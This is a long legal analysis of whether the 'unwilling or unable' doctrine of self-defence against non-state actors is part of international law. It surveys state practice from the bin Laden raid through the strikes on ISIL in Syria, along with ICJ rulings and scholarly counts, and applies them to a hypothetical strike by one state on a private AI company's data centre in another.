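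The United States gave Pakistan no notice because it feared that a warning would compromise the mission. Unnamed officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Obama had decided to "cut Pakistan out of the loop" because he mistrusted its intelligence services. Deeks infers that the United States had judged Pakistan unwilling or unable to deal with bin Laden, though it had not asked Pakistan to act. Almost every other state that publicly defended a strike of this kind said it had first asked the host to act. Deeks would excuse a threatened state from asking only if it has strong reasons to think the host is colluding with the group or that the request would be futile or damaging.

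Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the official justification on a law blog seventeen days after the raid. Chachko and Deeks record that he referred back to principles from his March 2010 speech, in which he had said that the decision to target a particular person would depend on how imminent the threat was, the sovereignty of the other states involved, and "the willingness and ability of those states ...". Koh presented the host's willingness and ability as one of several considerations, and he did not say how much evidence of unwillingness a state needs.

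In May 2013 the Obama administration made the test part of its published rules for killing terrorists outside active war zones. Before any strike, officials had to conclude that the host government "cannot or will not effectively address the threat to U.S. persons". The administration issued these rules as policy, so they are weaker evidence of *opinio juris* than a claim of legal right made to the Security Council.

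The raid damaged relations with Pakistan. According to another press report that Deeks cites, the United States may have promised not to repeat it.

### The letters on Syria

By September 2014 the Islamic State (ISIL) held large parts of Iraq and eastern Syria. Iraq told the Security Council that the group directly threatened Iraq's people and territory from a safe haven across the border, and it asked the United States to lead an international campaign against the group. Iraq could consent to air strikes on its own territory but not to strikes in Syria.

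The United States began bombing in Syria in September 2014 and justified the strikes in a letter to the UN on 23 September. It argued that a state may defend itself against attackers based in another country if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop them from using its territory, and asserted that the Syrian government "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". It said it was striking ISIL in collective self-defence, on behalf of Iraq. In the same letter, it justified strikes on the Khorasan Group, a cell of al-Qaeda members in Syria, by citing "terrorist threats" to itself and its allies, without naming an attack the cell had carried out.

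Other governments took longer to decide. The Netherlands judged in September 2014 that the evidence did not support strikes in Syria. By June 2015 it had concluded that ISIL was directing continuous attacks on Iraq from its headquarters in Raqqa and sending fighters and weapons over the border, and that Syria could not stop them. Britain also relied on a direct link between ISIL's presence in Syria and its attack on Iraq. David Cameron told Parliament in November 2015 that the Assad government was "unwilling and/or unable" to prevent that attack, but Britain's letters to the Council did not use the phrase.

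Chachko and Deeks collected the letters that states sent to the Security Council under Article 51. They do not give the same reasons for acting without Syria's consent:

| State | Date | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 September 2014 | Syria "cannot and will not" confront ISIL's safe havens |
| Canada | 31 March 2015 | States may defend themselves if the host is unwilling or unable to prevent attacks |
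| Turkey | 24 July 2015 | Syria is "neither capable of nor willing" to prevent threats from its territory |
| Australia | 9 September 2015 | Syria's failure to constrain ISIL's attacks on Iraq shows that it is unwilling or unable |
| France | 9 September 2015 | ISIL attacks from Syria and threatens France, and Iraq asked for help |
| Germany | 10 December 2015 | ISIL occupies territory that Syria does not effectively control |
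| Denmark | 13 January 2016 | Iraq's request, collective self-defence and Resolution 2249 |
| Norway | 3 June 2016 | Iraq's request, collective self-defence and Resolution 2249 |
| Belgium | 9 June 2016 | ISIL occupies territory that Syria does not effectively control, an "exceptional situation" |

Canada and Australia repeated the American wording almost exactly. Turkey applied it to threats against itself as well as to collective defence. The letters from France, Denmark and Norway, as Chachko and Deeks quote them, do not mention whether Syria was willing or able to act.

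Belgium's legal ground was narrower than the American one. Belgium argued that because ISIL had occupied part of Syria, and the Syrian government no longer governed there, states that ISIL had attacked from that area could defend themselves in it. Belgium did not claim a right to strike anywhere that a government was unwilling to act. Germany had used nearly the same words in a letter six months earlier, but nine days before that letter the German cabinet had told parliament that Syria was "not able and/or unwilling" to stop the attacks.

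The Belgian position resembles the one the United States took in 1970, when it told the Council that it was confining its operations in Cambodia to border areas the Cambodian government no longer controlled. The Belgian position would not have covered the bin Laden raid, since Pakistan governed Abbottabad. It would not help V in the AI case either. If H's police patrol the streets around the company's data centre and H's courts can order the company to close it, V cannot argue that H has lost control of the area, however foolish V thinks H's policy is.

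Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, used similar facts in an April 2016 speech to support the broader American position. He said that a state's inability is clearest where it has lost or abandoned effective control of the area the group operates from, as Syria had in much of its east and north-east. His argument left room for less obvious cases of inability.

More controversially, according to an essay in Just Security, the United States holds that it need not ask the host state for consent before acting, and that it may reject an offer of consent if the host insists on coordinating the operation. Syria made such an offer in August 2014, when its foreign minister said that his government was ready to cooperate against ISIL, and that strikes without its agreement would be aggression. The United States regarded Assad's government as neither legitimate nor effective and did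 not take up the offer. H might likewise offer V joint inspections of the company's data centre, and V might refuse because it did not trust H's inspectors. V could then cite the Syrian case to call H "unwilling" even though H had offered to help.

### Objections and Resolution 2249

On 11 September 2014, before the bombing in Syria began, Russia's foreign ministry said that strikes without Syria's consent or a Security Council decision would be "an act of aggression, a gross violation of the norms of international law". Its ambassador repeated the point in the Council eight days later. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, also called the strikes illegal. Syria itself rejected the doctrine, and Chachko and Deeks list it among six objecting states.

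Russia and Iran had both defended their own actions with similar arguments, Russia over the Pankisi Gorge and Iran over northern Iraq. Iran told the Council in 1996 that it was attacking an Iranian opposition group there because Baghdad did not effectively control the region. Their change of position makes their views on the law less persuasive, but the United States also changed its position, having criticised Russia in 2002.

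On 20 November 2015, a week after ISIL's attacks in Paris, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2249. It described ISIL as a "global and unprecedented threat to international peace and security" and called on states that had the capacity to take "all necessary measures" against the group in the parts of Syria and Iraq that it controlled. The Council normally uses that phrase when it authorises force, so the resolution can look like the approval that Russia had said was missing.

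The resolution did not authorise force, however. The Council did not say it was acting under Chapter VII of the Charter or use the word "authorises", and it required that any measures comply with international law, "in particular with the United Nations Charter". A state that had no right to bomb ISIL in Syria before the vote therefore gained none from it. This ambiguity helps explain the unanimous vote, because Russia could still argue that the Charter required Syria's consent and the United States could still argue that it was acting in self-defence.

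States nonetheless used the resolution. Denmark wrote that it was acting "as called for by the Council", but it also had to invoke collective self-defence because the resolution did not supply a legal basis. The Council had settled some of the disputed facts in these states' favour by finding that ISIL held a safe haven in Syria and had the ability and intention to attack again. A state planning to strike an AI project would benefit from a similar finding, even if the Council was too divided to authorise force.

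### Escalation in Syria

In June 2017 an American fighter shot down a Syrian warplane. The United States said it was defending the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia that was fighting ISIL and that the Syrian government regarded as separatist. Russia then announced that it would treat American military aircraft in certain areas as legitimate targets. Just Security's essay identifies four overlapping claims of self-defence: by the United States and the militia against ISIL, by Syria against the militia, by the United States against Syria, and by Russia, on Syria's behalf, against the United States. The United States and Russia reached an accommodation and did not fight each other. In January 2018 Turkey sent troops into Syria against Kurdish armed groups, also claiming self-defence, and Syria pledged to resist what it called Turkish aggression.

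The operation began against a private group but brought the intervening states close to war with Syria and its ally. The United States had told the Security Council that it was fighting ISIL and al-Qaeda in Syria, but it could not keep Syria's forces out of the conflict. V would face the same risk if it attacked a company whose host state had a capable air force or a powerful ally.

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in November 2025 its successor joined the American-led coalition against ISIL. States no longer need the doctrine to justify operations the new government has agreed to, but the legal claims they made between 2014 and 2016 remain the main evidence that governments accept the doctrine.

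### Pakistan's strikes in Afghanistan

India has also carried out such strikes in Pakistan. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber attacked in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group based in Pakistan. Twelve days later India bombed what it called the group's training camp at Balakot, Pakistan. India's foreign secretary said that his government had repeatedly urged Pakistan to act and had received no concrete response. He also said that credible intelligence of another planned attack made a "preemptive strike" necessary. He did not use the words "unwilling or unable", and Chachko and Deeks class the case as ambiguous.

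Pakistan later adopted the argument it had resisted. It accuses the Taliban, who have governed Afghanistan since 2021, of sheltering Tehreek-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), a militant group that attacks Pakistani soldiers and civilians. In October 2025, explosions in Kabul that the Taliban blamed on Pakistani air strikes led to days of border fighting before Qatar and Turkey mediated a ceasefire. The fighting resumed in 2026.

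On 16 March 2026 Pakistani jets hit the Omid drug rehabilitation centre in Kabul, where more than a thousand patients were staying. *Switched Sides*, a student's post on the Fordham International Law Journal's blog, reports at least 143 dead and more than 250 injured. Afghan officials said more than 400 people died. Pakistan's information minister called the strike "precise, deliberate, and professional" and said it had hit "military and terrorist infrastructure". Satellite images showed heavy damage but no weapons or military vehicles. The post also says that Pakistan denied the strike, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement.

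Pakistan has not set out its legal case. The post infers that Pakistan relies on the doctrine, since Pakistan says the Taliban will not stop the TTP and claims a right to defend itself. The Taliban deny involvement and say the TTP is a homegrown Pakistani group that existed before they returned to power. Pakistan sent no letter to the Security Council under Article 51, and the centre stood about 150 miles from the provinces where the UN has located the TTP's main operations. The post concludes that Pakistan had the better argument when it objected to American drones, and argues that the strike would have broken humanitarian law even if Pakistan had a right to defend itself.

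The Kabul strike is weak evidence of customary law, because the government that bombed its neighbour did not report the strike or state a legal ground for it, so other states had no claim to accept or reject. But the strike shows how easily a state under attack can adopt the doctrine, whatever it said before.

### What these cases have in common

In every case since 1980, the threatened state was fighting an armed group, such as a guerrilla army or a terrorist network, whose members intended to kill. The factory in Khartoum was a civilian business, but the United States attacked it because it considered the factory part of al-Qaeda's operations. No state has used the doctrine against a company because of what its product might do.

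The groups had also already carried out attacks, or the threatened state said they had. ISIL was fighting a war in Iraq when the coalition entered Syria, and the PKK and PLO had long records of attacks. The justifications for the American strikes on the Khorasan Group and India's strike at Balakot relied most on the threat of future attacks. But the Khorasan Group belonged to al-Qaeda, which had killed thousands of Americans, and India was responding to a bombing that had happened less than two weeks earlier.

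In each case the threatened state also claimed that attacks would continue unless it used force, and it pointed to evidence such as camps, supply lines, fresh intelligence, or a pattern of raids. Critics often disputed the evidence, but it concerned the plans of people who had already shown their intentions.

Most of the host governments had little or no control over the area the group operated from. Iraq had lost its north, Syria had lost much of its east, and Lebanon's government did not control the PLO. Where the host did control the area, as Pakistan did in Abbottabad and the Taliban did in Kabul, the threatened state relied on the host's unwillingness to act or on its own mistrust of the host, and the facts were harder to establish.

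A private AI project would differ from these cases in most respects. The company in H has no fighters and may not have attacked anyone. V's evidence of future harm would be predictions about how a machine will behave, and H's government could probably enter the building with a court order. V can rely more on what states did in Pakistan and Syria if its case is closer to the established pattern, for example if it can show that the company's system has already disabled V's hospitals and is still attacking them.

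## Is the doctrine part of international law?

No treaty contains the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, and the International Court of Justice has never applied it. Supporters must therefore show that it follows from Article 51 or has become customary law. Opponents rely on the Court's rulings about private armed groups and on the host state's own rights. Far more governments and lawyers accept that a private group can commit an armed attack than accept that the victim may cross a border to strike the group, and several arguments for the doctrine prove only the first point.

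### The Court on private armed groups

In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the United States argued that Nicaragua had committed an armed attack by supplying guerrillas in neighbouring states with weapons, money, training, safe havens and command facilities. The Court judged the claim by Article 3(g) of the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, which it treated as customary law. Under that article, a state commits aggression if it sends armed bands to carry out attacks as grave as those of a regular army, or if it has "substantial involvement" in such attacks. According to Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, the Court excluded weapons supplies, logistics and "other support" from the concept of an armed attack.

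If arming guerrillas is not an armed attack, failing to restrain them cannot be one either. H would therefore not become V's attacker merely by leaving the company alone. But the United States had used force against Nicaragua itself, so the Court had to decide when a state counts as the attacker. It did not have to decide whether guerrillas could be attackers in their own right, as the doctrine's supporters claim.

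Judges Schwebel and Jennings dissented. Schwebel thought Nicaragua's help to insurgents in El Salvador amounted to substantial involvement. Jennings objected that under the ruling a state could do almost anything short of attacking with its own forces, and its victim could not lawfully respond in self-defence. Tsagourias also thinks the Court read Article 3(g) too narrowly. He reports that the drafters replaced "open and active participation" with "substantial involvement" and meant the new phrase to cover looser forms of complicity, including toleration. If he is right, V could treat H as an attacker for knowingly sheltering a company that was attacking V, and would not need the doctrine. His reading would not help V against a government that had tried and failed to stop the company. Brunnée and Toope, however, write that during the drafting even the states that wanted a broad definition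 accepted that only attacks with direct state support could be aggression.

In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court rejected Israel's claim of self-defence and treated Article 51 as concerned with attacks by one state on another. *Save in the Common Interest* (Stahn 2025) emphasises a narrower reason the Court also gave, that Israel itself controlled the territory and the threat came from inside it. V could reply that this reason does not apply to its case, because the company in H operates abroad. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal criticised the opinion. Kooijmans complained that the Court had ignored a "new element" in the Security Council's resolutions after 11 September 2001, which had recognised self-defence without mentioning an attack by a state.

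The facts of *Armed Activities* (2005) came closer to the doctrine. Uganda had kept troops in the Democratic Republic of Congo after the Congolese government withdrew its consent. Uganda's military command wrote that successive Congolese governments had not controlled all their territory, and that Uganda needed to neutralise rebel groups there. The Court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence because it found "no satisfactory proof" that the Congolese government was involved in the rebels' attacks. It added that it had "no need to respond" to the question of whether states may defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

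These two statements are hard to reconcile. If attacks by rebels alone could justify force in Congo, the Congolese government's innocence would not have been enough to defeat Uganda's claim. Judges Kooijmans and Simma regretted that the Court had missed a chance to refine its 1986 position. Stahn infers that the Court has never fully ruled out self-defence against private attackers. In the Congo judgment, the Court also warned that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's limits. H would quote that warning if V's case rested on fear of what an AI system might do.

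None of these rulings binds V or H, because a judgment binds only the parties to the case and an advisory opinion binds nobody. Many governments nonetheless treat them as the correct reading of Article 51.

### The host that has attacked nobody

H keeps its rights under Article 2(4) whatever the company has done. In 2018 the International Law Association, a worldwide society of lawyers, concluded that Article 2(4) covers force inside another state's territory even when the target is only a private group. V therefore needs a justification that holds against H as well as the company.

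Tsagourias thinks that supporters of the doctrine have not found a legal basis for it. He considers it a leap to borrow from neutrality law, because those rules were made for states at war with each other. In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles under which a victim state would not need the host state's consent if the host were unwilling or unable to act. Tsagourias finds no legal basis for this in the principles, and Bethlehem himself did not present them as settled law. Another explanation is that a strike is a kind of sanction that presses the host to do better. This fails if the host government did its best, because it may have broken no duty.

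Supporters usually appeal to necessity, arguing that V must be able to reach the attackers where they are if nothing else will end the attacks. This explains why V needs to act in H, but opponents ask why H has to accept this. According to Brunnée and Toope, a host that is willing but too weak to stop the attackers must either consent to foreign strikes or suffer them anyway.

### Article 51 and the resolutions of 2001

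The argument for the doctrine starts from the text of Article 51, which applies if an armed attack occurs "against a Member of the United Nations" and does not say who the attacker must be. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this argument in September 2019 and held that the wording does not rule out private attackers, or absolutely prohibit defensive measures that harm the state the attackers operate from. In its view, the fact that past threats came mostly from states does not limit the right of self-defence. But the court called this wider reading only "at least tenable" and did not go as far as calling it correct.

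The best evidence that private groups can commit armed attacks is a pair of Security Council resolutions adopted after al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. The Council adopted Resolution 1368 on 12 September and Resolution 1373 on 28 September, both before the United States began bombing Afghanistan. In both, it recognised the inherent right of self-defence without identifying a state as the attacker.

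The resolutions are much weaker evidence for the doctrine. When the United States and Britain reported their operations to the Council that October, they stressed the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda, and Brunnée and Toope point out that neither state invoked the unwilling-or-unable standard. The two states' argument was closer to "substantial involvement". The Council had not addressed whether a state may strike a private group in a country that gives the group no help. V could therefore cite the resolutions to show that a company is legally capable of an armed attack, but not to show that H must tolerate V's response.

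States have since reported more military action against private groups under Article 51, and Stahn sees this as a sign that they want to justify such action within the Charter. His examples include Kenya's operation in Somalia in 2011 and Egypt's strikes in Libya in 2015. The Egyptian example is doubtful because Egypt appeared to tell the Security Council that Libya had consented, according to Chachko and Deeks. When Colombia struck a rebel camp in Ecuador in 2008, the Organization of American States condemned the raid as a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty.

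The United States has kept using the doctrine. In August 2022 it told the Council that Syria's government was unwilling or unable to stop militias linked to Iran. In 2024 American and British forces bombed the Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, over attacks on ships in the Red Sea, and Stahn thinks their justification relied on the doctrine's logic. Just before the strikes began, the Council had adopted Resolution 2722, which took note of states' right to defend their vessels "in accordance with international law". Supporters and opponents of the doctrine could both accept that wording, as they could with the Council's 2015 resolution on ISIL.

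### Counting the states

Chachko and Deeks looked for every case since 1945 in which a state had used force against a private group in another country without that country's consent. They sorted the states by the legal reasons they had given, and added a few that had commented on the test without using force. In October 2016 they found:

- explicit endorsement by ten states: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel
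- implicit endorsement by Belgium, Iran and South Africa, which gave similar reasons without using the phrase
- nine ambiguous entries, for states that gave no clear legal reason or a different one
- four objectors: Syria, Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela

They say they concentrated on support for the test, and classing each state by its strongest statement also favours that side. However, they count Venezuela as an opponent, although the statement they quote only reaffirms Syria's sovereignty and does not discuss the test.

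Brunnée and Toope went through the same states and accepted only five as supporters, with Britain doubtful. They removed Germany and Belgium, whose letters relied on the Syrian government's loss of territory. The Czech defence ministry had written that it was "not sure" the test was part of customary law. Russia had abandoned the test over Syria, and Canada had ended its air strikes under a new government. Brunnée and Toope were too strict in leaving out the Netherlands, whose government had set out the test in three parts for its parliament in 2015.

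Other counts give different figures:

| Source | For the doctrine | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Chachko and Deeks, October 2016 | 10 explicitly, 3 implicitly | 4 |
| Chachko and Deeks, as since updated | 10 explicitly, 3 implicitly | 6 |
| Brunnée and Toope, to May 2017 | 5 | 120 states for a narrow Article 51 |
| Stahn, 2025 | 9 named for the broad version, 4 for cases where the host lacks control | 6 named, plus China, which requires consent |

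Stahn lists Azerbaijan, Denmark and Estonia among the doctrine's supporters. He puts Belgium and Denmark in both of his groups, although Chachko and Deeks class Denmark as ambiguous. Together, the two sources list eighteen states as supporters, fewer than one in ten of the UN's 193 members. The eighteen include Russia and Iran, which both called the American strikes in Syria illegal.

In a 2024 paper on cyber activities that bears on AI, Austria treated a host state's inability to act as part of what makes a private cyberattack an armed attack. Tsagourias notes that the paper leaves open whether the victim may then strike the attackers or the host state.

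### Objections since 2016

The four original objectors had all complained about the bombing of Syria, and Ecuador had also protested the Colombian raid on its territory. Brazil and Mexico, which Chachko and Deeks added later, rejected the rule itself, outside any particular crisis. Brazil told the Security Council in May 2018 that it did not accept self-defence against private groups, whether or not the host state is unwilling or unable to stop them. Mexico told the General Assembly's legal committee that October that Article 51 does not cover an attack by a private group with no connection to a state.

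In early 2021 Mexico convened an "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal gathering where Council members hear from other states and outside experts. There it rejected both the doctrine, which the United States supports, and Belgium's narrower argument that a host has lost effective control of its territory, because neither appears in Article 51. Tsagourias cites the statements of Mexico, Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam as evidence that the doctrine's status remains unsettled. India told the meeting that the source of an attack, "whether a state or a non-state actor, is irrelevant". That supports self-defence against private groups, but it does not settle what the host must tolerate.

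In September 2016 the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 120 members, declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The declaration did not mention the doctrine, and the Movement's members do not all agree. They include India, as well as Bahrain, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, which supported the strikes on ISIL. In 2018 the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean expressed concern that governments were justifying counterterrorist force only after using it, and asked for a more open debate. These statements make it hard to claim that the states in either group have accepted a wider right of self-defence, though neither proves that every member rejects the doctrine.

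### What silence proves

Most governments have never stated a view on the doctrine. Under the International Law Commission's approach, a state's silence counts as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Syria and Lebanon plainly had reason to react when foreign forces bombed their territory, and both protested. Distant governments had less reason to speak. They may also have had little opportunity, because a state invoking Article 51 reports to the Security Council, on which most states do not sit. Stahn says the Council should be more than a "letter box" for these reports and wants procedures that let other states respond to them.

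Even where silence does amount to acceptance, a state accepts only the claim made to it. The governments that bombed ISIL gave several reasons, so a state that did not object may have accepted Iraq's right to collective defence, or Syria's loss of control, without accepting any general rule. After Brazil and Mexico had rejected the rule in general terms, their silence about a later strike could hardly count as agreement. No state has claimed a right to strike a company over its AI system, so V cannot infer from other states' silence how they would react.

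### Have powerful states changed the law?

Brunnée and Toope argue that a few mainly Western governments have deliberately tried to create a new legal rule and have so far failed. They call this effort norm entrepreneurship and think the evidence for the rule is partly circular. In January 2017 Britain's attorney general said that a number of states had confirmed the unwilling-or-unable test. He cited the Chachko and Deeks survey, which counts Britain as a supporter because of what its prime minister had told Parliament. In December 2016 the White House cited three letters to the Security Council as support for the test, and attributed to France a letter that Canada had sent.

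The American, Canadian and Australian governments wrote in their letters that states "must be able" to defend themselves in these circumstances. Brunnée and Toope read this as an argument about what the law should allow. They suggest that a government sure of its right would have written that states can defend themselves.

They also object to the quality of the rule, using criteria from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that laws must be general, public, clear, free of contradiction and possible to obey. The test does badly on clarity, so they call it too vague for other states to review. They compare this problem with a warning by Abram Chayes, a State Department legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Chayes explained that the United States had avoided claiming self-defence against the Soviet missiles because such a claim would have let each state judge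 for itself when to use force. V would face the same criticism if it alone decided that an AI system was dangerous and that H had failed to deal with it.

Brunnée and Toope would accept a narrower rule that applies when a group has displaced the government from part of its territory, or when the government harbours terrorists and refuses to act against them. H still governs the land around the data centre, so V would have to argue that H's treatment of the company amounts to harbouring terrorists. That argument would hardly work if H simply disagreed with V about the system's risks.

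Olivier Corten asked in the title of a 2016 article whether states had accepted, or could accept, the unwilling-or-unable test. Brunnée and Toope list him among the scholars who conclude that it has not become customary law. Corten treats self-defence as an exception to the ban on force. Lawyers who take this view usually interpret self-defence narrowly, so that the exception does not undermine the ban.

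Stahn accepts that the wording of Article 51 allows self-defence against private groups and thinks that "the clock cannot be turned back". He objects to the condition that the United States added in 2014, because it has no basis in the text and the intervening state decides for itself whether it is met. H could be called unwilling merely for dealing with a threat in a way V did not like. He would treat the doctrine "at best" as one indicator of whether force is necessary. He also describes a middle position, taken by France and Germany, that allows self-defence against private groups only if they resemble states. ISIL met that condition because it governed cities, but a software company would not.

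The doctrine's defenders include Michael Wood, another former British legal adviser, who finds "considerable support" for the test in state practice and scholarly writing. Brunnée and Toope reply that the writers he cites identify only three states as unequivocal supporters, but that figure comes from Deeks's 2012 article, which predates the letters on Syria. In 2018 the International Law Association also saw "growing recognition" that states may sometimes defend themselves against private attackers abroad whose conduct is not attributable to the host state. Defenders can add that necessity and imminence are also vague, yet nobody proposes to drop them from the law.

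The best argument for the doctrine is practical. Even Brunnée and Toope, who criticize it, agree that a state under direct attack cannot be expected to remain passive. Deeks warned that such a state would probably ignore a rule that offered it no remedy, and would then strike without considering the host state first. This argument is strong for a country whose hospitals are under continuing attack, but much weaker for one that fears a future attack and still has time to negotiate.

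### Tsagourias's alternative

Tsagourias agrees with the critics that the doctrine is not a reliable legal basis, but he defends force against private attackers on other grounds. He argues that self-defence is a separate right, older than the Charter, rather than an exception to Article 2(4), and that the drafters placed it in Chapter VII beside the Council's own powers. He points out that in *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities* the Court examined self-defence first and turned to the ban on force only after rejecting that claim. If the right is independent, an armed attack need not come from a state, even though Article 2(4) governs only relations between states. Whether an attack has occurred is then a question of fact, and the victim may respond against whoever carried it out.

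Under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence. Tsagourias argues that this covers the incidental harm that lawful self-defence does to other states' rights. On his view, V would infringe H's sovereignty by bombing the company but would not be responsible for the infringement.

Tsagourias discusses two weak points in his argument. The Commission left open whether Article 21 has any effect on third states such as H. And if the strike breaches Article 2(4), Article 26 may rule out the excuse, because it does not allow a state to justify breaching a peremptory norm. Tsagourias replies that only the ban on aggression clearly has that status, whereas the ICRC gives it to the whole ban on force. He also suggests that a strike with no hostile intent towards H may not breach Article 2(4)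 at all. He admits that lawyers disagree about this, and his 2021 book with Russell Buchan took the opposite view.

He supports the suggestion about intent by noting that host states generally complain of violated sovereignty, not unlawful force. The evidence is mixed, however. In 2024 Iran condemned the strikes on the Houthis as a violation of Yemen's territorial integrity, a term from Article 2(4), and in 2014 Russia warned that bombing Syria without its consent would be aggression.

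If Tsagourias is right, V could still have a case for using force even if the doctrine is not part of international law. It would need to prove that the company had committed an armed attack and that force was necessary and proportionate, conditions his article leaves aside. H's conduct would then matter again, because force would not be necessary if H were about to close the company.

### What the evidence supports

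V could make a good case that a private group can commit an armed attack. The text of Article 51, the resolutions of 2001 and two decades of practice support this view, while the Court's language and the objections of states such as Brazil and Mexico weigh against it. A claim to strike a group in territory that the host government no longer controls is more contestable, but several European governments made it over ISIL, and the Council had confirmed the facts they relied on. The evidence for a general right to strike wherever the host is unwilling or unable is much weaker. Custom requires widespread, representative and consistent practice, and support for this rule is none of these. V would need this general right because H controls the land the data centre stands on.

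A lawyer defending the strike would therefore have to concede several points:

- The International Court of Justice has never upheld a strike on this ground. Its rulings lean the other way, though it has not ruled out self-defence against private attackers.
- Few states clearly endorse the doctrine, and some of those that have used it condemned others for doing the same.
- If H has objected as consistently as Brazil and Mexico, it could claim to be exempt even if the doctrine did become custom.
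- The states that used the doctrine were fighting armed groups, so V would be asking other governments to extend a disputed rule to a new kind of case.

The lawyer would do better to present H's unwillingness or inability as evidence that force was necessary under Article 51 than to claim that the doctrine is an established rule. France, Denmark and Norway reported their strikes on ISIL in Syria as self-defence without mentioning the doctrine.

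## When does a host state count as unwilling or unable?

Even if the doctrine is law, V still has to judge H's government, and Deeks found almost no discussion by states or scholars of how to do so. She collected thirty-nine cases from nearly two centuries in which one state used force on another's territory without consent, against a private group or a third state. From them she drew six factors for a threatened state to weigh, which later writers have tried to make stricter. The factors are hardest to apply when the host is a capable government with its own reasons for letting a group stay, as Qatar was when Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025.

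Deeks took the factors mostly from what intervening governments had said in their own defence, assuming they had put forward the facts most likely to persuade other states. She relied less on other states' reactions because many were political rather than legal. She admits that her method favours states strong enough to intervene, but argues that a detailed test would bind those states and that they are more likely to respect standards that reflect concerns they recognise.

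### Deeks's six factors

The threatened state should first seek the host's consent or, failing that, a way to act together. In 1877 the US Secretary of War told General Sherman to invite the Mexican authorities to cooperate against raiders crossing into Texas. Under a 1984 agreement with Iraq, Turkey could pursue Kurdish guerrillas across the border. Cooperation lets the two states pool their intelligence and makes their armies less likely to clash by accident. It also means a second government has checked whether the threat is real. A refusal to consent may count against the host later, but it does not settle whether the host is unwilling or unable.

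The second factor is the threat. Deeks argues that the threatened state should consider how widely the group operates, how sophisticated its attacks are, how many members it has in the host state and how senior they are, and how soon it may strike again. If a group has killed hundreds of people, runs several training camps and plans more attacks within the week, the threatened state can reasonably demand a great deal of the host.

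Third, the threatened state should ask the host to act and give it time to do so. During the Second World War, Britain asked Norway to bring the German ship *Altmark* into Bergen and check whether it was carrying British prisoners, before British forces raided the ship in Norwegian waters. The host may not know about the group, and without this step, Deeks argues, it would be strictly liable for every attack launched from its soil. The host may ask for proof, which the threatened state may not want to give if doing so would expose intelligence sources. Deeks expects other governments to challenge a state that withholds its evidence, unless that state can show afterwards by less sensitive means that the group was there.

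The exception for futile or dangerous requests is narrow, and states have made requests even to hostile hosts. The United States asked the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and Portugal sought cooperation from African neighbours that were openly helping its enemies. A hostile host that expects a strike may decide that the group is no longer worth protecting. How long the host should have to respond depends on how close the next attack is. If an attack is already under way, the threatened state may not have time to ask.

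The fourth factor is whether the host controls the area and has the forces to act. Cambodia was clearly unable to act in 1970. Its army had only about 30,000 men, and Prince Sihanouk admitted that he could not remove the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong from the northern provinces they controlled. The case was less clear in Georgia in 2002, where the government insisted that it was restoring order in the Pankisi Gorge and the United States had announced a programme that April to train and equip Georgian troops. Deeks suggests that this may be one reason other states condemned Russia's bombing, since Russia seemed to ignore a host that was willing to act and becoming more capable.

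Deeks's next factor is the host state's own plan for dealing with the threat. She imagines a rebel group of a thousand fighters in Bulgaria that keeps attacking Macedonia. Bulgaria offers to send police, but Macedonia thinks soldiers are needed. Macedonia should judge the offer as a reasonable state would, accept it if in doubt, and reconsider if it fails. Bulgaria does not have to promise to catch every rebel, because even a strong state could rarely do that. Deeks found few cases in which a threatened state had reviewed such a plan, so she bases this factor more on her own reasoning than on state practice.

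Last, the threatened state may draw inferences from past dealings. In the *Caroline* affair, Britain complained that an American militia regiment had looked on while rebels fired from an American island. Such evidence becomes outdated if the host changes its government or improves its army, and Deeks would still require the threatened state to make a new request. She also urges more caution if no attack has ever come from the host's territory, and particular caution if the threatened state is acting against a first attack that it only expects. V would be in that position if the company's system had not yet harmed anyone.

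Deeks gives the factors no fixed weights, and they can support different conclusions. When Colombia bombed a camp of the FARC, a Colombian rebel army, just inside Ecuador in 2008, Colombia's president said that the group had crossed from Ecuador about forty times in five years. Ecuador said that it had destroyed forty-seven FARC camps in 2007 alone and that Colombia should have sought its consent. The destroyed camps could show that Ecuador was willing to act, or that it could not keep the group out. Deeks claims only that her factors would have led both governments, and the regional body that condemned the raid, to argue about questions like this one.

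### Inability and refusal

*Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors* (Gill and Tibori-Szabó, 2019) describes three ways in which a state can be unable to act. Its government may have collapsed, as Somalia's had for years. It may have a functioning government that is too weak to confront a well-entrenched group, as Lebanon's was with Hezbollah in 2006. Or it may have lost control of part of its territory, as Syria had. An unwilling state controls its territory and could stop the group but chooses not to.

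Only an unwilling state breaches its duty of due diligence. But Gill and Tibori-Szabó argue that neither unwillingness nor inability creates a right to use force unless there is an armed attack and no other way to stop it.

Couzigou (2017), in *The Right to Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, does not think the test is part of existing law, but she proposes criteria for it. To judge whether a host is making a real effort, she would have the threatened state check:

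- whether there has been a continuous pattern of attacks from the host's territory
- whether the host treats such attacks as crimes
- whether it investigates them in detail
- whether it arrests, prosecutes or extradites the people responsible
- whether it complies with any Security Council sanctions against them.

A government does most of these things in public, through its laws and courts, so outsiders can check them more easily than its intentions.

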